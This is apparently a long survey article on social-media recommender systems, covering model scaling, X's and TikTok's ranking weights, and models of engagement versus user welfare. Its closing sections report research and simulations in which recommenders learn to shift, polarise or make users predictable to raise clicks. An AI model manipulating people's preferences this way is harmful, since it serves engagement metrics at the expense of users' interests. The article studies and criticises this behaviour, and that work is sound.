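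Larger models also need more data to achieve their full gains. On Douyin's live-streaming service, Jiang and colleagues needed 14 days of records to train a model enlarged from 30 million to 90 million parameters, and 60 days of records for one enlarged from 500 million to 2.3 billion. The 2.3-billion-parameter model was 0.41% better than its predecessor after 30 days of records and 0.70% better after 60. The service produces 17 billion records a day, or about a trillion in 60 days. Kuaishou's OpenOneRec project similarly concluded that data should grow faster than parameters as computation increases. Few companies can collect a trillion records in two months, which gives the largest platforms an advantage that others cannot easily match by buying hardware.

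### What the live tests measured

The live results are large by the standards of the industry, but none of these tests changed size alone.

Meta got a 12.4% rise in its main engagement event by replacing one model design with another. The new model used 285 times as much computation and took different inputs, so the test doesn't show how much of the rise came from size.

In a live test, ARGUS raised total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood of a like by 6.37%. The tested model had 126 million parameters, because a live test of the 1-billion-parameter version would have cost too much. It was the first model at Yandex to use up to 8,192 past events, up from 1,024. In offline tests, lengthening the history from 2,048 to 8,192 events raised the accuracy gain from 2.32% to 2.77%, a slightly bigger improvement than came from increasing the number of parameters eightfold. Yandex's three earlier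 offline models each had 18.9 million parameters and added between 0.52% and 1.00% to listening time. The later two used more kinds of behaviour than the first.

*Sona Technical Report* describes similar results at Yandex, which gave one group of listeners a system with a small ranking module and another group the same candidates ranked by a larger teacher model. The teacher has 0.6 billion parameters, most of them in embedding tables. Listening time rose by 1.62% with the small module and by 4.32% with the teacher, but size may not explain all of the difference, because the teacher read about 8,000 past events and the small module about 2,000. In a later test, Yandex dropped the teacher and gave the small system the longer history, which raised listening time by 6.30%. The tests ran separately, so the difference between their results is only suggestive.

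In ByteDance's offline tests, the previous design improved purchase predictions by 0.84% over the plain network, and TokenMixer-Large improved them by 0.94% at about the same size. Enlarging TokenMixer-Large ninefold, to 4.6 billion parameters, raised the improvement to 1.14%. By this rough comparison, the added size contributed about twice as much as the redesign. In live use, the larger models raised shopping orders by 1.66%, the value of goods sold per person by 2.98% and payments in live streams by 1.4%.

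Xu and colleagues at Netflix ran a 1-billion-parameter model for a week on requests from a million users without showing them the results. It predicted long-term taste 22.5% better than a 2-million-parameter model. However, the researchers had also changed the training target from the next title alone to several future titles, and in a separate test that change improved performance on the same task by about 20%. Size may therefore account for only a small part of the gain.

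VISTA improved on Meta's previous sequence model by 0.5% in the main consumption metric and by 0.2% and 0.04% in two others. Chen and colleagues consider even a 0.01% gain in the last metric substantial.

### Whether larger models are better for users

All these tests measure engagement, sales or revenue. The only score with "satisfaction" in its name is ByteDance's advertiser satisfaction score, which rose by 2.0%. None of the tests measured users' sleep, mood or regret, or whether they were glad of the extra time or purchases, so the tests cannot show whether larger models harm or benefit users.

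In principle, the effect of a larger model depends on the ranking score. If the score rewards watch time, a better model will find more videos that people enjoy and also more that they cannot stop watching. Zhai and colleagues suggest that models that process long histories could connect a recommendation today with its results much later, and so reduce clickbait and fake news. That would require the company to choose a long-term outcome and train the model for it, not just make the model larger.

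A direct test would give two groups of users the same ranking formula and inputs but models of different sizes, then survey both groups and measure how much time they spend on the platform.

Companies have begun to measure the models' side effects on variety. Sona recommends from a smaller part of Yandex's catalogue than the system it replaced in the test, and Yandex wants a trial of several months before releasing it to everyone. PLUM, by contrast, spread YouTube views over more videos.

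## The ranking score: how predicted actions are combined

A larger model better predicts what a person will do with a post, but people at the platform still have to choose which reactions should move a post up the feed, and by how much.

### From clicks to minutes

When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company. YouTube accepted the loss because it expected people to get more out of the videos they opened.

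Watch time is harder to predict than whether someone will click. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube predicted it with a small change to an ordinary click model. Suppose YouTube shows a video to 1,000 people, and 50 of them click and watch for four minutes on average. That makes 200 minutes in total, or 0.2 minutes per showing, which is the number the model has to estimate. An ordinary click model would learn odds of 50 clicks to 950 non-clicks. YouTube multiplied the loss on each click by the minutes watched and gave each non-click a weight of one. The model then learns odds of 200 to 950, or 0.21, which is close to 0.2.

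The approximation works only because clicks are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 people clicked and each watched for four minutes, the true figure would be 2 minutes per showing, but the model would learn odds of 2,000 to 500, or 4.

A video with a misleading thumbnail might get clicks from 10% of people, who leave after half a minute. It would score about 0.05, against 0.2 for the honest video with half as many clicks. But scoring by watch time also favours long videos. If someone gives up on an hour-long video after 15 minutes and loves a three-minute song, the abandoned video still gets five times the credit.

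### Many reactions in one sum

Most large platforms now use a weighted sum of several predicted reactions, which as a formula is:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability of that action. For watch time, the score uses a predicted number of seconds instead. Some systems multiply the predictions rather than adding them, so one factor near zero pulls the whole score down, whereas in a sum a high chance of a like can make up for having no chance of a reply. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that used weighted multiplication to combine predictions of engagement, such as clicks and watch time, with predictions of satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals.

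Twitter, as X was then called, published some of its weights in 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and a report had a weight of about −369, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply:

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.0635

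Post B has a 2% chance of each:

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28

B scores more than four times as high as A, although the person is five times as likely to like A. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the person will report B, B's score falls to 0.28 − 0.369 = −0.089. A report probability of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, is enough to drop B below A.

According to Twitter's notes on the 2023 model, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. If people like 2% of the posts they see and reply to 0.07%, for instance, weights of 0.5 and 13.5 give both actions an average contribution of about 0.01. A large weight may therefore mean that the company wants an action, or only that the action is rare.

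Training cannot find the weights from the logs, because no log entry records the right balance between a like and a reply. Engineers look for that balance by running A/B tests of different weights. But 30 weights with three possible values each give about 200 trillion combinations, which is too many to try them all. *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes a partly automatic search at LinkedIn. The company first states how much it values each of its metrics. A statistical model then estimates the combined result for untried weights, and the program tests the most promising ones on users.

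The weights are also policy choices. In 2018, for example, Facebook raised the weight of comments and similar reactions under the name "meaningful social interactions". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms change their weights often and Twitter had already updated its list once since publishing the code.

### X's 2026 code

X has since replaced the 2023 ranker with a transformer adapted from Grok-1, an openly released language model. The code is in the x-algorithm repository on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. X lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven of them normally raise a post's score, including likes, replies, reposts, shares, following the author and dwelling on the post. The other four lower it: marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking the author.

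The network scores each post using the person's history but not the other candidates, so X can store the score and reuse it in a different batch. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which is based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes quickly may get posts from the same pool.

VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that the January 2026 release included the formula but not its weights. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but still omitted the formula's weights. X published them on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). That release made the repository 10 to 15 times larger, and X's Keith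 Coleman said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that people would be "fairly shocked" by it.

The table compares these weights with Twitter's. The August figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's listing. It agrees with *A Like Is Worth 0.5* wherever both give a number. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the AI model Claude.

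| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | no separate weight | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | no separate weight | 20 | 20 |
| Sending by direct message | no separate weight | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | no separate weight | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
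| Muting the author | shared | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | shared | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

With the August weights, post A scores 0.055 and post B scores 0.11, so B's score is now twice A's, down from more than four times. If B is an original post and its author and the viewer follow each other, it scores 0.41.

The last case results from a deliberate change. X began to favour posts from mutual followers in July, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, remarked that this should not have been necessary. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for these posts, so a post gains almost nothing if the viewer is unlikely to reply to it.

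Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would double every score. The penalty for "not interested" has increased in absolute terms, as Mick reports, but the weight of a like increased by a larger proportion. A predicted "not interested" therefore offset 86 equally likely likes in August and only 79 in December. The penalty did increase relative to those for mutes and reports.

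According to Mick's record, X changed the weight from −43.2 to −47.52, then to −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes made it larger in magnitude by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that X's engineers more likely adjusted the weight by trial and error, watching the metrics, than calculated it.

The formula multiplies each action's weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take that action. It doesn't count the reports or likes a post has already received. Many readers of the August code therefore erred when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If 500 people report a post, the formula still subtracts little for a viewer the model considers unlikely to report it, although the reports may affect the next round of training or lead moderators to remove the post. According to a comment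 in the code, the weights reflect how often people take each action, as they did in 2023. This may be why a block has a smaller weight than a mute, which is a milder act.

Dwell time has a weight of only 0.004, but it can still be an important signal because the weight applies to each predicted second. Fifteen seconds would add 0.06, more than post A's entire score. This comparison is rough, since the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

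### What happens after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* sets out a series of rules, written and tuned by hand, that X applies after the model has made its predictions. X describes the new system as having no hand-engineered features and few heuristics, which is fair as a description of the model's inputs but not of these later steps.

If the weighted sum is negative, X maps it to a narrow range just above zero, below the scores of all posts with a positive sum. Post B, with its 0.1% chance of a report, would therefore stay in the pool, but at the bottom. There are only 35 places for a few thousand candidates, so the viewer would probably never see it.

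To stop one person's posts from filling the feed, X multiplies the score of each further post by the same author by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

where k is the number of the author's posts ranked above it. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts by people the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts by people the viewer does follow. A further step looks at roughly the top 150 posts and trades some score for variety, so that near-copies do not appear together.

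Another rule, a form of exploration, favours small accounts. In August, X could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place. By December the follower limit was 50,000, according to Mick, and X tried such posts only on people who read the post's language.

Filters then remove some posts whatever their score. X is stricter with recommended posts than with posts from followed accounts, which skip 26 of the checks. The reasoning is that a spam filter set to catch nearly everything also catches harmless posts, and that losing one from a stranger matters less than losing one from an account the viewer follows.

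People can also use published weights to game the feed. Within days of the August release, the trade press was turning the code into posting advice, as in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). X now labels posts written to bait replies, shares or clicks, and says that a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is active, because the public code lacks the final switch.

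### An audit of the older repository

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called Twitter's 2023 release highly redacted and incomplete. The original repository stayed online, X updated it in September 2025, and X's help pages still refer to it. Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of that version in November 2026. They did not examine the newer x-algorithm repository, so the gaps they list don't apply to it.

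The repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer started at the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it until they reached something X had not released. They also checked that the feed uses each component, because a release can contain code that nothing calls.

They then graded the components by how much an outsider can learn about each from the repository. At best, it contains both the rule and its numbers, as with the 48-hour age limit, but for other components it contains only the rule. For the ranking models, it contains only the request to an outside service and the format of the reply. For a few components, such as the table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed, it contains little more than a name.

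The audit found 13 dead ends, meaning points where running code depends on something missing from the release. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the instructions and definitions behind Grok's labels for spam and low quality, the on/off switches for several parts of the system, and the values of the ranking weights. All 30 weights are in the code with a default of zero, which would give every post a score of zero. Most could take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. X loads the real values while the system runs, and they can differ between experiment groups, so X may rank two people's feeds with different weights on the same day.

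In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark by 4 for the account's followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer has those multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model. Depending on the model's parameters, it may raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect, and an outsider cannot tell which without testing the model.

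Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that no longer exist, in old code that the current feed doesn't use. Without the check for unused code, they would have counted these as further gaps. Similarly, a suspicious line that someone finds by searching a release may be in code that never runs.

X's August release covers the newer system and includes much of what the audit found missing from the old one, most importantly the weights. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X uses the published code and numbers.

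### TikTok's formula and the official descriptions

TikTok has not published its ranking code. In 2021 the journalist Ben Smith obtained an internal document called *TikTok Algo 101*, which engineers had written for colleagues without technical training. His article in the *New York Times*, *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, gives this formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

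E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value that TikTok attaches to that reaction. This is the same kind of weighted sum that Twitter used, with viewing time added. The document, which TikTok confirmed was genuine, gave no values for the Vs and stated that the equation in use was much more complicated. According to the document, the goal was to increase daily users through retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

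The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. TikTok's public explanation lists user interactions, information about the video, and information about the user, such as language and location. According to TikTok, a viewer finishing a long video counts for more than the viewer being in the same country as its creator. Meta publishes long lists of predictions for its feeds, as in the Reels example, but not the weights it gives them.

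Users can learn from these descriptions which reactions may matter, but not whether an angry comment counts for more than a minute of contented viewing, because the descriptions omit the weight given to each reaction.

### Scores that look further ahead

A weighted sum of clicks, likes and minutes spent covers only what a person will do with one item in the next few minutes. Companies have tried several ways to account for later behaviour in the ranking.

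Reinforcement learning can give a recommendation credit for what happens after it. Suppose a person watches one video for 8 minutes and then leaves. Another video holds them for only 3 minutes but leads them to watch two more for 10 minutes each. If minutes on each later video count for 90% as much as minutes on the one before, the video watched for 3 minutes earns 3 + 9 + 8.1 = 20.1 minutes of credit, while the one watched for 8 minutes earns 8.

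*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method at YouTube. The main difficulty was that the logs came from older models, which had shown some videos far more often than the new model would, so the researchers reweighted the logged results. If the new model would choose a video 10% of the time and the old one chose it 2% of the time, each logged result for that video counts five times as much. The system optimised over a longer horizon, but YouTube still judged it by viewing. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, had called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with a rise of nearly 1% in views across the site.

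Kuaishou made return visits the objective. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to shorten the time between a person closing the app and opening it again. For each request, the model chooses the weights that combine the predicted reactions, rather than choosing the videos directly. The weights can therefore vary from person to person and from one moment to the next.

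Cai and colleagues explain that return visits are a poor training signal. The result comes hours or days later, after dozens of videos, and a person may stay away because of an exam or a holiday. Very active users also return soon whatever they see. The researchers nevertheless report that their method increased retention and daily users in live tests, and Kuaishou adopted it throughout its app. A short gap between sessions may mean that the person enjoyed the last one, or that they have a habit they would like to break.

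Surveys measure more directly what people think of a video. According to Goodrow, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's ratings. It tests the model on answers held back from training.

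Weighting watch time by a predicted rating can change which video ranks first. Suppose a person would watch one video for 10 minutes with a 30% chance of rating it highly, and another for 6 minutes with an 80% chance. Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a high rating gives 3 valued minutes for the first video and 4.8 for the second, so the second ranks higher. YouTube has not published how much weight it gives ratings relative to clicks and plain watch time. People who answer surveys may differ from those who dismiss them, and a model trained on the answers would apply the respondents' tastes to everyone.

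### How far "maximises engagement" is true

Critics and companies both describe these feeds as maximising engagement. As a description of the ranking score, this is only roughly right.

Twitter's formula ranked post B above post A, even though A had more expected likes and replies (0.101, compared with 0.04 for B). A feed that maximised the number of reactions would have chosen A. The formula instead maximises a weighted total, and the company chose the weights. Saying that a feed maximises engagement leaves out the choice of weights, which is the part a company could most easily change.

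Some predicted actions have negative weights, so a post can rank lower because the model predicts that the person will dislike it. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed Twitter's high weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. But mutes and reports are also recorded behaviour, so the formula can reflect dislike only if people act on it.

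X deliberately gives up some predicted engagement through some of its later rules, which leave the feed with a lower total score than the same candidates would give without them. The penalty for repeated authors can replace a post the person would probably like with one they are less likely to react to. Spam filters remove posts that might have drawn many replies.

Such rules may still raise engagement in the long run, because people leave a feed that is repetitive or full of spam. A company that judges its rules by A/B tests on return visits would keep such a penalty if it increased those visits, just as it would keep a better click model. We could tell whether a platform puts anything above engagement only if we knew which changes it kept even though they permanently lowered its main metric. The published code contains the rules the platform kept but not the test results.

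## Theory and simulation: what maximising predicted engagement should do to users

Economists and computer scientists have used models and simulations to predict how a feed that raises engagement affects its users. They describe three ways higher engagement could leave people worse off: people may watch things they do not value, the feed may change what they want, and creators may change what they make. Such models can show that these effects are possible and under which conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often the effects occur.

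### When people watch more than they want to

Suppose the time a user spends on each item would be worth 0.3 to them elsewhere, so they benefit from watching an item only if it is worth more than 0.3. On feed A, they watch 5 items worth 1 each, for a net value of 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5. On feed B, they watch 20 items worth 0.2 each, for a net value of 20 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −2. Engagement is four times as high on feed B, but the user would have been better off not opening the app.

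Many models of users assume that people's choices reveal what they value, which is called revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption. It compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

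In their model, two decision-makers share one person. "System 1" is impulsive. After each item it wants another with probability p, and the person then carries on automatically. Otherwise "system 2", which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content and q its span. The expected net value of a session is

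(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and its expected length, in items, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the person wants, and the second covers the overrun.

Feed A fits this model with v = 1, W = 0.3, q = 0.8 and p = 0. If the platform makes the content more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net value to the person |
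|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 0.92 | 16.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.93, each visit would leave the person about 0.5 worse off, so they stop opening the app. Engagement rises steadily and then collapses, which resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the highest engagement gives the user exactly zero net value.

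In this model, people correctly predict what an average visit is worth to them, so Feed B would get no visits. It could get visits only if people misjudged that value, or if leaving had drawbacks such as losing touch with friends.

Session length alone is not enough to tell which kind of change a platform has made. Raising the span of feed A from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session to 10 items and doubles its net value to 7. Raising moreishness from 0 to 5/6 instead also gives 10 items, but the net value falls to 2. The platform in this model wants to make its users as well off as possible, but it goes wrong by treating long sessions as evidence that it has.

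More moreish content can also be better content. If each item's value rises with its moreishness (v = 1 + p), the best feed for the user has a moreishness of about 0.75. The user watches 8 items and gets a net value of 6.3. Raising moreishness further increases engagement but lowers net value, which reaches zero when the user watches about 33 items.

Engagement is a good guide to welfare under two conditions: none of the feeds the platform could offer is very moreish, and all of them have about the same average value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues put a number on "good". If moreishness never exceeds α, and average values stay within β of some value v₀, then choosing the most engaging feed instead of the best one costs the user at most

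2β × (length of a session with the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1 and a best session of 5 items, the loss is at most 0.31 out of 3.5. With α = 0.9, the upper limit on the loss is above 9, so it guarantees nothing. The condition on average value matters even when nothing is moreish, because a feed can also keep people longer by being slow to give them what they want. For example, a long series of instructional videos takes up more time than one short video that answers the question.

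Under the model, a platform could find out what kind of content it has by asking people after a session how worthwhile it was. The expected value of a session eventually falls with its length if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness.

Treating system 2's wishes as the person's real ones is a value judgement that no data could settle. A platform could also object that it doesn't maximise session length. In *Ranking by Engagement*, a note for the Integrity Institute (a network of people who have worked on platform safety), Cunningham (2023) argues that companies care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Low-quality content typically hurts retention, and Facebook found that in most cases demoting clickbait and similar posts made people return more often.

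This objection has some force. In the model, people visit whenever they expect to be no worse off for it, so a feed worth 3.5 and a feed worth 0.05 get equally many visits. Real people's alternatives vary from day to day, so they would probably visit the feed worth 3.5 on more days. Retention should therefore be a better guide to value than session length, but it is still far from perfect because, according to Cunningham, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics are often good for both engagement and retention.

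### Temptation and the alternatives outside the app

If behaviour is a poor guide, a platform could try recommending whatever is most valuable to the person. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why this often fails. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later.

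In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the person gets out of it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The table shows invented values for a person who weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, in the app | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
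| Popular science show, in the app | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat video, in the app | 1 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Online gambling, elsewhere | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Exam revision, elsewhere | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture achieves nothing, because the person gambles anyway. They would choose the science show over gambling and gain 5 from it. Adding the cat video to the list reduces that gain to 1, so a longer list can do harm. If the alternative is revision, the lecture is the best recommendation because the person will ignore it and go back to work.

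Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these values, and how likely each alternative was, should recommend one item at a time, choosing the one with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that the person does something else. In their simulation of 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside alternatives, this method beat rankings based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate the values from past choices and ratings.

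When the simulated platform had more enriching content than the alternatives, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by ratings, because it kept them away from those alternatives. Whether an engaging feed harms users therefore depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing.

Anwar and colleagues also tested the method with MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record what people were shown and turned down, so the researchers simulated the clicks, using choice parameters estimated with their own model. The method did best in this test, but on simulated clicks that followed its own assumptions. A real platform would also need to know how valuable its users' alternatives are, which the researchers suggest measuring with short surveys. They expect the model to suit YouTube or Netflix better than feeds of short posts, where people take in nearly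 everything on the screen.

### The argument that feeds make people predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made a well-known argument that recommenders change what people want, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes his summary of what reinforcement learning does to a user: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". The system can then send things that the person will predictably click on. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter had earlier argued in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) that a sufficiently sophisticated feed algorithm could learn to manipulate its users.

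Russell's argument has four premises:

1. The system maximises clicks over the long run.
2. What people see changes what they want.
3. People with predictable tastes click more.
4. Training finds the recommendations that make tastes predictable.

Long-run training exists, as at YouTube and Kuaishou, but many feeds rank by predicted reactions to a single item.

There is some evidence that exposure changes what people want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites research in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. But a change in behaviour can also mean that the system has detected an existing taste. The extra celebrity viewing after the short-video platform's bedtime campaign, for example, could reflect either a taste the platform had missed or one the campaign created.

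The premise about predictability needs the most correction, because a user can be easy to predict and still click very little. If someone clicks on 2% of everything, a model that always predicts 2% has an average log loss of only 0.098, but a feed that maximises clicks gains almost nothing from this person. Someone who clicks on 60% of cooking videos is harder to predict, with an average log loss of 0.673 on those videos, but is far more valuable to the feed.

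Clicks rise when a person has a strong taste that the system can identify. A person who clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 30% of political ones produces 30 clicks per 100 items, however the feed mixes the two. Someone who clicks on 60% of cooking videos and no political ones can produce 60 if the feed shows only cooking. The argument is therefore stronger if "predictable" means having narrow, strong tastes.

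Whether training would find a way to produce such tastes depends on the training method, and researchers have studied this mainly in simulations.

### Why next-click training differs from long-run training

In a hypothetical example, a feed can show a person one of two videos today. A cooking video has a 50% chance of a click and leaves the person unchanged, so tomorrow's best video will also have a 50% chance. A political video has a 30% chance today, but it strengthens a taste that raises tomorrow's chance to 80%. The expected number of clicks over the two days is 1.0 if the feed starts with cooking and 1.1 if it starts with politics.

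A model trained only on the next click correctly learns that the cooking video has a 50% chance of a click and the political video 30%, so the feed shows the cooking video. The loss for today's prediction doesn't include tomorrow's click, so training doesn't reward the political video for its effect on the person. A model trained to maximise long-run clicks credits each video with the clicks on both days, so it learns to show the political video.

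A system that predicts only the next click can still change people as a side effect. If angry posts get more immediate reactions, the system ranks them higher, even without training on later behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that this may be part of why angry content and clickbait spread, although supply and demand or the structure of social networks could also explain it.

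Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how the incentive to change people can return even when each model trains only on the next step. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1, so constant defection earns −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. Programs that trained only on the immediate reward learned to defect, as intended.

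Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so they multiplied. The population often ended up cooperating, even though nobody had changed the reward or told any copy to look ahead. Populations cooperated more often when they were larger and when copies were replaced more frequently.

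Q-learning, a common learning method that keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, a version that counted only immediate rewards still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came just after earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher. Its estimates therefore attributed the effect of the previous action to the current one.

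Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article raised a simulated reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time and, every ten steps, kept the ones that best predicted what readers would click. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests shifted sooner and further from where they started.

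Better predictions might have caused some of that shift, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The ones that had gone through selection shifted readers more when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Changing readers seems to have helped only fairly accurate recommenders, even though every recommendation in the simulation changed someone.

A company that runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version has the best retention performs a slower kind of selection. Each person normally stays with one version throughout a test, so a version that makes its users easier to retain will have better retention figures. The selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the simulation, because companies compare a limited number of versions over weeks, and selection can favour a way of changing users only if one of those versions already changes them that way.

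Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to influence users by rotating the recommenders among separate groups of users, so that none stayed with a group long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. The nearest equivalent on a real platform would be to move people between versions of the recommender during an A/B test, which would make the long-term effects of any version harder to measure.

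### Simulations of a recommender that shifts preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether a system that learns to optimise for the long run would polarise people if it had a way to. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what people want.

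Their simulated recommender chose 30 political articles in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It served five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The simulation included one rule of persuasion: whenever left- or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule drew on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation among Twitter users.

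The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the person's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the person rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which the person did click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The rule did not affect centrists, and they received articles that fitted their original tastes. The recommender treated new types of user the same way.

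Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best. The alternative got about as many clicks. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. It also means that a platform in this simulation would have lost few clicks by forbidding manipulation.

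The experiment used ordinary Q-learning because this algorithm provably converges on the best strategy in a small problem like this one. The result is therefore evidence of what an ideal learner would do. Large recommenders have no such guarantee, so they may not behave the same way.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared next-step and long-run learners. In the simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, and users get more from items that point the same way. All the users started with tastes near 130° and gradually moved towards tastes that their feed seemed likely to satisfy, losing some enjoyment of what they already liked. Users also chose less randomly when their tastes were in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

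Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices by the tastes people had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as a rough stand-in for how tastes change naturally. They also trained versions of the recommenders that counted all three scores equally, which penalised engagement that came from changing people's tastes.

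| Items judged by | Next-step | Long-run | Next-step, with penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

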